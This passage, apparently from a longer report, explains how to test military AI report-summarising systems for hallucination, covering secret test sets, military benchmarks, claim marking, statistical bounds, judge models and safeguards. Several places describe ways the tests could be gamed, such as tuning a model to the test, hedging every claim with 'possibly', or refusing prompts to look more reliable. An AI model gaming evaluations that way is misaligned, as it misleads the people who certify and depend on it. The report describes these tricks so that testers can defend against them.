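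Civilian agencies are also moving towards testing models on data that vendors don't hold. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

### When few people can check the answers

Secrecy protects a test set from developers, but classification also keeps out people who could find its mistakes. Every marker needs a clearance, and some checks may need a higher clearance than the reports do. For example, a tester may need the full intelligence list of enemy units to confirm that a made-up bridging company doesn't exist. Otherwise, the tester could invent a name that belongs to a real unit, and the brief writer would lose marks for accurate details.

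Outside researchers have found errors in the answer keys of public benchmarks. They couldn't check a secret benchmark, so errors in its key could last for years. A second cleared team could rebuild the key for a sample of windows without seeing the first version. A high rate of disagreement would show that the original key was unreliable. If a vendor disputed a result, one of its cleared employees could examine the marked items in a government office. Testers would then have to move those items to the shared set.

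An army could also build an unclassified test set from an exercise, in the same report format, and let outside experts inspect it. Their review would expose faults in the method and the marking rules, but not in the classified answer key. Before treating the unclassified set as a guide to the classified one, the army would have to check that the brief writer's hallucination rate was similar on both.

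### Renewing the set

Even if nobody leaks a test set, it becomes less realistic as units change their names, new weapons enter service, and report formats change. The manual allows for an independent set that grows more comprehensive over time, with the planned growth written into the test documents. For the brief writer, testers might replace a quarter of the windows every three months and release the retired ones to the contractor as shared test data. The Pentagon's target for fielding a new model is 30 days, so testers can't wait until one arrives to update the set.

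A new test set may be harder than the old one, which would make the brief writer seem to have got worse. Testers can check by running an open-weight model, kept unchanged, on both sets. If that model's hallucination rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the new reports are probably harder.

### What the published military test sets cover

There are few military benchmarks to borrow from. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found that defence accounts for about 2 per cent of benchmarking studies, and that most of those concern cyberattacks and biosecurity. It found no active repository of tests for military workflows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says the department lacks standardised, enforceable AI safety benchmarks, particularly for open-ended uses, which would include writing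 briefs.

ARMOR 2025 has 519 multiple-choice questions, each with three options. They come from the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation. One concerns an attack likely to cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

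Johns and colleagues report testing 21 models, although their accuracy table lists 20. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. Refusals were rare; Qwen 3 Next 80B, for instance, refused nine questions, or 1.7 per cent. Johns and colleagues counted every refusal as a failure because all the questions concerned lawful conduct.

They suggest that procurement officers could require a model to pass the benchmark before it joins a secure network. That might be sensible for a system that advises on rules of engagement, but a pass would be weak evidence about hallucination. Guessing scores about 33 per cent, and models get no credit for admitting ignorance. They also answer from memory, without being given the relevant rule. Johns and colleagues observe that some models invent rules when asked to justify an action. This is a real hallucination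 problem, but a test that accepts only A, B or C can't measure how often it happens.

The closest published test of military factual accuracy comes from Korea University and Hanwha Systems, the South Korean defence company that paid for most of the research. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) introduces 2,638 open-ended and 973 multiple-choice questions created from US doctrine and defence news. A judge model grades the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness, relevance and overall quality, and the grades are converted to a 100-point scale.

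| Model | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | Correctness score for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 72.9 |
| Salute-LLM | 86.0% | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1% | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.0% | 55.4 |

Salute-LLM is Qwen3-8B-Base with further training on military material. It beat the larger Qwen3-30B by eight points on multiple-choice questions but scored slightly lower for correctness on written answers. A vendor that quoted only the multiple-choice result would make the model seem better than both results together suggest. The correctness score is an average grade, not the share of claims that are true, so it can't be converted into a hallucination rate.

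The quality checks were fairly loose. GPT-5 filtered the questions before being tested on them, which may have given it an advantage. Five practitioners from a defence company accepted all 400 questions they audited, but a question could fail one criterion, such as factual correctness, and still be accepted. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the test mostly covers public, English-language and American material, and they don't intend it for operational use.

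MilBench, a test from the US Army's Futures Command, measures how much a model knows about the Army, according to Johns and colleagues. Park and colleagues say two other benchmarks, MilGLUE and JointStaffBench, mainly cover static knowledge or reasoning about scenarios. Boyce et al. (2026) discuss a military-specific benchmark alongside the US Army War College's oral exam, in which faculty grade students on how well they integrate course concepts, think strategically and communicate. The rubric doesn't grade factual accuracy separately, so a persuasive answer with a wrong date might still pass.

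NATO has research groups on military uses of language models but appears to have published no benchmark of the models' factual accuracy. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that one group stressed the need to handle military jargon and another listed hallucination among the unwanted behaviours of commercial models. Johansson and Riihonen also tried Microsoft Copilot on a handbook, a passage from it and a mission report. They judged that it summarised them well but did not count errors. When they repeated a conversation about military uses on another day, Copilot gave a different list of suggestions for no apparent reason. Testers should therefore run each window through the brief writer several times, because a single brief without errors may be luck.

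### Mystic Depot

The Pentagon has asked industry to fill part of this gap. In March 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence launched a project called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) quotes their solicitation for government-specific benchmarks and an "evaluation harness". The harness is software that connects to any vendor's model, runs the tests and reports the scores.

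The benchmark methods had to work for unclassified, secret and top secret tasks. The harness had to run on unclassified systems, in classified clouds and on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems. The press accounts don't mention a separate accuracy standard for each classification level. Running the harness on an air-gapped network would largely solve the problem of sending test questions to a vendor, if the vendor agreed to install its model there.

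Bidders also had to explain how their benchmarks would resist gaming, in which a developer tunes a model to the test without making it better at the job. The obvious defences are to keep the questions secret and to replace them. ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site, reports that benchmarks should break each mission into measurable tasks, adapt as models change, and use open models to set fair baselines. Testers could also use those open models as a fixed comparison when they replace old questions.

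Other requirements would suit the brief writer. Peck reports in Military Times that the harness must simulate degraded networks and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The system must also give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". None of the three accounts mentions hallucination or a limit on false output, so a bidder could apparently meet the listed requirements with benchmarks that measure only speed or task completion.

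The government intends to use the harness across many programmes. Reusing the software makes sense, but each use still needs its own reports and answer key. Bids were due on 24 March, less than two weeks after the solicitation came out. No award or test result appears to have become public since.

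## Scoring the output and proving an error rate

After the brief writer has run on the test set, testers have several hundred briefs and an answer key for each window of reports. Markers count the hallucinations, and testers then calculate how high the true rate could be, because even a large test covers only a small part of what the system will write.

### Splitting briefs into claims

Markers can split each brief into claims and check each one, as FActScore does. *VeriFastScore* (2025) calls this method "decompose and verify". The rule for splitting sets the denominator of the hallucination rate. "Four trucks crossed the bridge heading north at 06:10" could be one claim or five (number, vehicle, place, direction and time). If only the direction is wrong, the sentence's hallucination rate is 100 per cent when it counts as one claim and 20 per cent when it counts as five. A vendor who could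 choose the rule could therefore cut its reported rate by up to four-fifths without changing the system. The brief writer's limit of 1 in 1,200 came from a workload of 20 claims a brief, so markers have to split briefs the way the army did when it counted that workload.

A language model can do most of the splitting. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 machine-split claims and found that 409 were faithful to the original text and that the model had missed three claims. Links between facts are a weak point. *VeriFact* (2025) concentrates on answers containing links that extraction tools often capture only partly or miss. If a brief reports that a convoy turned back because a bridge was down, the splitter may list the retreat and the broken bridge, both true, but leave out the invented link between them. Markers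 should therefore read the whole brief as well as the list of claims.

### Labelling each claim

Markers label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and count the last two as hallucinations. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, uses nearly the same categories.

Inferences are harder to label. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, raters labelled some of a model's inferences, such as a judgement that a patient was stable, as hallucinations because nobody had stated them in the call, though the raters did not report them as inaccurate. Several other times, the model recorded a drug as given when a doctor had only considered or prepared it. The brief writer could make both kinds of mistake, by turning "trucks loading fuel" into preparations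 for an attack, or a planned patrol into a completed one. A workable rule is to accept a claim that follows from the reports by counting or simple arithmetic, and to label any other inference unsupported.

The rules also have to cover hedged claims. Annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, treated a wrong answer as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination if the model had expressed uncertainty. This fits the definition of a hallucination as a false claim stated as fact, but a vendor could exploit it by making the brief writer put "possibly" before every claim. Testers should report false hedged claims separately.

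Two people should independently label a share of the claims so that testers can report how well they agree. Raw agreement is almost useless when errors are rare. If each person labels 10 of 10,000 claims as hallucinated, with no overlap, they still agree on 99.8 per cent of the claims. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In this example kappa is about 0, and it would be 0.80 if the two people had labelled eight of the same claims as hallucinated.

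In *DEER* (2025), two people judged whether sources supported 100 claims, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.80. The *Halluscoring 2026* annotators, who compared answers with verified ones, reached 0.94 to 0.98. Practice improved agreement in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), where three annotators decided which sentences contained factual claims. Their agreement, measured on a similar scale, rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one.

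People agree much less on difficult items. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 items from 14 public fact-checking datasets and used language models to pick out 344 suspicious ones. Two annotators examined each of these for about four minutes and at first agreed on only 52.4 per cent. Seo and colleagues concluded that 6.7 per cent of the 1,749 items were mislabelled and 9.1 per cent were ambiguous. Labels with that many mistakes couldn't show whether a system meets a limit of 0.083 per cent.

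A marker who wrongly calls a claim false does little harm, because colleagues can re-examine the few claims marked false. Overlooked hallucinations are more dangerous, since nobody looks at them again. The overlap between two markers gives a rough estimate of how many were overlooked. If each finds ten hallucinations and eight are the same, each has caught about 80 per cent, so the total is about 12.5, of which they found 12 between them. The estimate will be too low if both markers miss the same subtle errors, which seems likely.

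### Omissions and abstentions

A system that writes nothing never hallucinates, so testers have to publish two other figures with the hallucination rate. The omission rate is the share of facts in the answer key that the brief leaves out. The abstention rate is the share of items on which the system declines to answer, and testers should give separate figures for items whose answer was in the reports and items whose answer was not. For example, leaving the line for enemy fuel stocks blank is correct if no report mentions fuel, but a failure if one does.

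*TrueBrief* (2026) found that shorter summaries tend to score higher on faithfulness, and therefore averages faithfulness with completeness. Like the F1 score, this average can hide unsupported claims, so a certificate needs separate figures for faithfulness and completeness. In medicine, reviewers for *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately in summaries of 100 hospital visits.

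Suppose a vendor cuts the brief writer's hallucination rate from 0.08 to 0.04 per cent by making it drop anything doubtful, and the omission rate for consequential facts rises from 5 to 30 per cent (illustrative figures). The staff would read fewer false statements, but their briefs would leave out nearly a third of the consequential facts the patrols reported.

### How many claims to check

A certificate should give an upper bound on the hallucination rate, a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. If a system hallucinates on one claim in 500, markers who check 1,000 of its claims will still find no hallucinations about 13 per cent of the time, and the vendor could then advertise a rate of zero.

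The standard choice is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. It is the highest error rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still turn up 5 per cent of the time. *COIN* (2025) sets out a proof that such a bound holds with the stated confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent claims is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives

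*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation is known as the rule of three. To show that the brief writer's error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,200, markers need to check about 3,600 claims and find no errors. Showing 99.999% accuracy would take about 300,000 error-free claims. At three minutes a claim, checking them would take one marker more than seven years of full-time work.

A single hallucination fails such a test, so a good system can fail by chance. Testers can reduce that risk by checking more claims and allowing one or two errors.

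| Hallucinations allowed | Claims needed for 1 in 1,200 | Claims needed for five nines | Chance that a system at 1 in 2,400 passes the 1 in 1,200 test | Chance that a system at 1 in 12,000 passes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 5,700 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 7,600 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |

A system with an error rate exactly at the limit passes each of these tests 5 per cent of the time. A system with half that error rate still fails more often than it passes. For a vendor to pass reliably, its system's error rate must be far below the limit, or the army must be willing to pay for a larger test.

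Software may give slightly different figures. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) uses a two-sided 95 per cent interval, whose upper end with no errors is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7/*n*. That would raise the requirement from 3,600 claims to about 4,400. Either method is defensible if the certificate names it. Methods that estimate uncertainty from the variation within the sample are not defensible here, because a sample without errors has no variation. An ordinary bootstrap, which redraws the sample many times, would give an interval from zero to zero. *Position* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximation in tests with fewer than a few hundred items. With errors this rare, the approximation also fails in much larger tests.

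All these numbers assume that markers notice every hallucination. If they overlook one in five, the clean test needs 4,500 claims instead of 3,600.

### Errors that come together

The binomial bound also assumes that errors are independent, but errors in the same brief often aren't. If the brief writer confuses two patrols, it may get the place, time and direction wrong together. Testers therefore learn less from twenty claims in one brief than from twenty claims in different briefs.

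Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the sample needed. *GYROval* (2026) gives the formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + *ρ* × (*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of claims in a brief and *ρ* is the correlation between them. When errors are this rare, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one claim in a brief is false, each of the others has roughly a 10 per cent chance of being false. With 20 claims per brief, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

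| Correlation within a brief | Design effect | Claims needed | Briefs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,600 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 10,400 | 520 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 | 20 | 72,000 | 3,600 |

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and a test that finds no errors can't correct it because there is nothing to correlate. Testers could estimate the correlation from briefs written by an earlier version or a weaker model that makes more errors. If those briefs contain dozens of errors, testers can use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related questions. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for this method.

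The design effect is only an approximation for rare errors, because Kish's formula describes how much an average varies between samples, while the chance of seeing no errors depends on how the errors cluster. At a correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial, a widely used model of clustered errors, gives a requirement of about 330 clean briefs, compared with 520 from the design effect. The design effect is therefore the more cautious choice here, provided that the correlation is right.

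Briefs from the same 12-hour window form a bigger cluster, because they draw on the same reports. If testers took 20 briefs from each window, the cluster would contain 400 claims, and even a correlation of 0.01 would produce a design effect of 5. Taking one brief from each of many windows is better, but each day has only two windows, so sampling 520 windows would use up almost nine months of a brigade's archive.

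The limit of 1 in 1,200 applies most directly to consequential claims. Each brief contains only about one, so testing them alone takes about 3,600 briefs. Marking 3,600 consequential claims at three minutes each takes 180 hours, compared with 520 hours for 10,400 ordinary claims, which would occupy three full-time markers for the whole of the Pentagon's 30 days. Somebody must still read all 72,000 claims in those briefs to find the consequential ones, following a written rule and without knowing which claims are false.

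### Letting a judge model do the marking

A judge model could mark 10,400 claims in an afternoon. Its accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated claims that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. Suppose they are 90 and 99 per cent. If the brief writer is exactly at its limit, the share of claims that the judge flags is

0.9 × 0.00083 + 0.01 × 0.99917 ≈ 0.0107

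or 1.07 per cent, about 13 times the true rate. Some 93 per cent of the flags are false alarms. A system that never hallucinated would score 1 per cent, so the judge's raw score hardly distinguishes a perfect system from one at the limit.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For hallucinations it becomes

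true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives the right answer, 0.083 per cent. But it depends on knowing the specificity very precisely. If testers believe it is 99 per cent when it is really 98.9, they will calculate a rate of about 0.20 per cent and fail a system that meets the limit. If it is really 99.1, they will calculate a rate below zero. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 sound claims, which is far more work than marking the test by hand.

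Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge estimates the error rate more precisely than people counting errors, for the same number of human labels. If the judge is right 99 per cent of the time on both sound and false claims, human counting is more precise by their formula whenever the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. At a true rate of 0.083 per cent, the judge would have to be right about 99.92 per cent of the time to match human counting.

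Few published judges come close to that. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on four sets of human-marked summaries. Without examples to guide them, all the judges averaged below 78 per cent balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The best result on the hardest set came from a judge that was shown nine other human-marked summaries of the same article. It caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries (81 per cent) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13 per cent). An army could copy this method when it tests a new model on old windows, since people would already have marked earlier models' briefs on the same reports.

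Results from 2026 vary enormously with the material.

- In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini-3 Flash missed none of 46 unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one, with three to five false alarms among 55 supported claims. But the sample contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini-3 Flash had passed and rejected, which would hide misses if it normally passes most claims.
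- On legal documents, GPT-5 found more than 80 per cent of misquotations and misrepresented content, while weaker models found around half, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026).
- *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. The best judge disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 per cent of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst on up to 29 per cent.
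- GPT judges caught only 9.3 per cent of the hallucinations in a mental health chatbot's replies in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), and 1.6 per cent on a second dataset.

A vendor may also quote a judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, which depends on how common hallucinations are in the sample. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a judge of computer code caught 93 per cent of hallucinations with a precision of 0.89, on a sample of 138 responses of which about a third were hallucinated. If a judge were equally accurate on claims from a brief-writing system that hallucinated at its maximum allowed rate, only about one flag in 70 would be right.

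A judge that works well on one model's output may fail on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Fiedler also found a case in which using the same correction for judge error on both models ranked the worse one first with high confidence. An army that changes the model behind its brief writer would need to check its judge again.

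The judge is still useful as a filter if it is given the field reports. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges did much better with the source document than without it, although their scores on a combined measure of precision and sensitivity rose only from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48, out of 1. People then check every claim the judge flags. On 10,400 claims from a system at the limit, the example judge would raise about 112 flags, which one marker could check in under six hours. About eight of the flags would be real errors, and the judge would miss one other error.

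The people checking flags should label each claim before they see the judge's reasons. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people who reviewed disagreements between a language model and a dataset's original labels often sided with the model. The model may well have been right, but a persuasive explanation could also lead reviewers to side with it.

People must also check a random sample of the claims that the judge passed, in case it misses some type of error. A clean sample of 1,000 would show only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the passed claims are false, which is more than three times the limit. To prove that the system meets the limit when the judge filters the claims, testers need to know the judge's sensitivity. They could plant 100 false claims and count how many it flags. If it flags 90, they can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 84 per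 cent of claims like those. Allowing for that and for clustering, they would need about 12,500 claims without a confirmed hallucination. Their overall confidence falls to 90 per cent because either the sensitivity estimate or the final bound could be wrong. This method saves a great deal of labour, but it depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones, and people tend to invent obvious errors.

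### Running the same reports again

A language model can turn the same reports into different briefs. It chooses each short piece of text at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it chooses a less likely piece. At temperature zero it should always choose the most likely one. Even then, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that repeated prompts produced distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9 per cent for llama3.1-8b. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that changing the processor or the number of requests handled together slightly changes the probabilities, which can significantly affect the text when the temperature is above zero. Testers should therefore use the settings that the staff will use and, if possible,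 the same hardware.

Judges also vary between runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times and found that Llama 3.1's accuracy varied much more than DeepSeek-R1's or Qwen 3's.

Extra runs are a poor substitute for extra reports. If testers run 180 briefs 20 times each, they collect 72,000 claims, but a damaged grid reference that always causes an error will produce the same error 20 times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, treats all runs of one input as a single cluster. *New Report*, from the US measurement agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar ones. A certificate needs accuracy across the wider population, because the staff will never see the test windows again. Most of the marking time should go to new windows, though running a few dozen of them ten times each would show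 whether the brief writer's errors are random or recur every time.

### Stopping a test early

Because marking is expensive, testers will want to check results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. But as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the guarantee of a fixed-size bound holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose testers plan for 3,600 clean claims, find an error, and extend the test to 5,700 claims with one error allowed, then to 7,600 with two. A system whose error rate is exactly at the limit would pass at one of the three stages about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5.

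Checking results more often during a test makes false findings more likely. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times during the test. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent wrongly found differences between the models in 30 to 51 per cent of runs. A method designed for continuous checking did so in 1.6 per cent.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, would suit the brief writer. Testers choose a rate much better than the limit of 1 in 1,200, say 1 in 12,000. As results come in, they update a ratio, which is the probability of the results at the better rate divided by their probability at the limit. The ratio starts at 1. Each sound claim raises it by about 0.075 per cent, and each hallucination divides it by ten. The system passes if the ratio reaches 20. A system whose true rate is at or above the limit has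 at most a 5 per cent chance of ever passing, however often testers check the ratio. If claims are independent, a system that makes no hallucinations passes after about 4,000 claims, slightly more than the fixed test needs, and each hallucination adds about 3,100 claims. Clustering increases both figures.

The choice of sequential method greatly affects how many claims a test needs when errors are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose bound to certify the hallucination rate of repeated answers to a single prompt. At 95 per cent confidence, its formula would need about 4.9 million error-free claims to establish a rate of 1 in 1,200.

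Stopping early also requires the briefs to arrive in random order and the system to stay the same throughout. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) sets both conditions for its own stopping rule. If testers began with briefs from quiet days, they could pass the system before testing it on a busy day.

Repeated submissions also make it more likely that a system passes by chance. If a vendor submits ten versions whose error rates are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent, even if testers use fresh windows each time. The certifying body should record failed attempts and require stricter results from later submissions.

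### Reports unlike the sample

Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to reports like those that testers sampled, however many they sampled. Suppose the brief writer is exactly at its limit of 0.083 per cent when an allied battalion joins the brigade and files reports in its own format. If those reports account for 10 per cent of claims and the brief writer hallucinates on 1 per cent of those claims, the overall rate rises to about 0.175 per cent, more than twice the limit.

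Testers can adjust for some changes, such as by giving night windows in the test set more weight if they expect twice as many night patrols next month. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows for known differences of this kind and bounds the chance that the next output will fail in a way nobody has yet seen. Testers can check that bound as often as they like and stop when it is low enough. If markers had already found wrong unit names and completed grid references in the brief writer's output, the bound would indicate whether more testing was likely to turn up a new type of error, such as swapped time zones. But weighting can't make up for a kind of report that is missing from the sample, so the army would have to sample the allied battalion's reports and mark the resulting briefs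 before relying on briefs drawn from them.

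## Showing that a mitigation works

A finished system's hallucination rate doesn't show which of its safeguards, if any, keep that rate low. An army needs to know this because a safeguard can fail while the model keeps running. If the brief-writing system's filter crashes, the watch officer has to decide whether unfiltered briefs are good enough to use, and only a test without the filter can show whether they are.

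Proposals for safeguards often describe them without showing that they work. Frunzeti and colleagues list high confidence thresholds, redundant processing, output templates and models that explain their reasoning, but give no measured effect for any of them. Any of these might help, but a safeguard can also backfire. For example, extra training on specialist material, which many vendors offer, can make hallucination much worse.

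### Testing with the safeguard on and off

Testers run the same windows of reports through the brief writer with the safeguard on and with it off, keeping the model, instructions and other settings the same. Markers label both sets of briefs without knowing which is which. Testers then report the change in the hallucination rate, the share of correct claims lost, and the added delay.

Testers need just one draft to evaluate a filter that only deletes claims. Markers label every claim in the draft, and testers check which ones the filter removed. Grounding changes the whole brief, so testers have to compare briefs written with and without it against the answer key. They should also run the system without the safeguard twice. Those two sets of briefs will differ by chance, and if adding the safeguard makes no bigger difference than that, the test hasn't shown that the safeguard has any effect.

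Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the claims the brief writer drafts are false, and that a filter catches 80 per cent of the false ones and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the true ones. Out of 10,000 drafted claims, the filter would block 160 of the 200 false claims and 490 of the 9,800 true ones.

| | Drafted | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| True claims | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
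| All claims | 10,000 | 650 | 9,350 |

Of the 9,350 delivered claims, 40 are false. This rate of 0.43 per cent is about five times the limit of 1 in 1,200, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise that the filter removes four out of five hallucinations. Three-quarters of the claims the filter blocked were true.

To meet the limit, the filter could let through no more than 7 of the 200 false claims, so it would have to catch about 96 per cent of them without blocking more true ones. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take a test on at least 76 false claims, with none missed. Or the vendor could keep the filter and reduce the share of false claims in the drafts from 2 to about 0.4 per cent.

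The army also has to decide what happens to blocked claims. If the brief writer drafts 4,000 claims a day, the filter blocks 260, of which 196 are true. Deleting all 260 without notice would leave gaps in the briefs. Sending them to an officer, at three minutes each, would take 13 hours a day.

### Grounding in documents

A grounded system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, gives them to the model and tells it to answer from them. The brief writer already receives every report in its 12-hour window, but it might also search older reports or the web.

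In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested two leading models of the time with and without web search. Each model answered an opening question and two follow-ups. In law, research and medicine, it had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a judge model fetched and checked the sources. In programming, the judge looked for commands and software packages that don't exist.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 without search | With search | GPT-5.2 without search | With search |
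|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The figures are shares of claims, except in programming, where they are shares of whole responses. Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but Claude's rate in programming and GPT-5.2's in law rose slightly, by amounts small enough to be chance. A buyer who needed a model only for legal research couldn't see this from an average.

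Search was much better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false accounts of real ones. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent, but the share whose content the source didn't support fell only from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent. Fan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models couldn't open many papers in PDF form. The brief writer wouldn't have that problem with typed reports, but a valid report number after a claim would still be weak evidence that the report supports it.

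Good documents can matter more than a bigger model. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write biographies of lesser-known people and gave them the relevant Wikipedia page. A small, four-billion-parameter model did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. But the researchers assumed that the search had already found the right page, which isn't guaranteed in a real system.

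Grounding can also fail when the documents contain no answer. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3 per cent on questions that it could answer from a single document, yet it invented answers to 30.4 per cent of questions about things that don't exist. Most models fabricated more when they had more text to read. The brief writer could therefore fabricate more on busy days, when it has more to read, so testers should report results for long inputs separately.

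A model may also treat its own earlier mistakes as source material. Fan and colleagues found that between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. If the brief writer receives the previous brief along with the new reports, it could repeat a false claim for days. Testers can check for this by planting an error in the previous brief and seeing whether the next one repeats it.

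When a grounded system makes an error, testers should record whether it had retrieved the right passage. If it hadn't, the contractor needs to fix the search. A better search won't help if the model had the right passage and misread it.

### Checking each claim against its source

The brief writer's filter could be a citation checker, which splits the brief into claims, fetches the report each claim cites, and uses a second model to check whether the report supports the claim.

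The second model needn't be large. Chen and colleagues compared language models with entailment models, small models trained to decide whether one text supports another. An entailment model with 184 million parameters performed comparably to a large language model with less than a hundredth of the computation. A brigade could run one on its own hardware with little delay.

Checkers are weakest on the errors that remain after grounding. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two people on more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with the people's consensus 97.0 per cent of the time on whether the reference was correct, but only 87.9 per cent of the time on whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on support 92.5 per cent of the time, so some of these cases were hard for people too.

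Small judges may also tend to accept too many answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60 to 65 per cent of the mistakes made by the three best small judges on maths and general reasoning were wrong answers accepted as correct, which is the dangerous kind of mistake for a filter. It is unclear how far this finding applies to field reports, because that share depends partly on how many wrong answers the judges see.

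A certifier should therefore ask for the counts behind the checker's accuracy, separated by type of error, because a checker might catch every invented regiment but miss most cases where the brief drops the word "probably". The false claims in the test should come mainly from the brief writer. The testers' judge model should also be different from the checker, because a model that did both jobs could miss the same error in the filter and in the test.

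### Withholding doubtful claims

To abstain, a system needs an estimate of confidence in each claim. If the estimate falls below a set threshold, a chatbot says that it doesn't know, and the brief writer leaves the claim out or flags it.

Refusals can make a model look more reliable than it is, as they did on SimpleQA. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommended software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest hallucination rate per response (2.15 per cent) but the highest per package mentioned (5.02 per cent), mainly because it refused 31.51 per cent of the prompts.

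Abstention works only if false claims tend to get lower confidence scores than true ones. Testers can check this by varying the confidence threshold below which the system withholds a claim. At each setting, they record the share of delivered claims that are false and the share of true claims withheld. If raising the threshold removes true and false claims in equal proportion, the confidence score is useless. The vendor should then fix the threshold before the independent test, because a threshold chosen from the test results will look better than it is.

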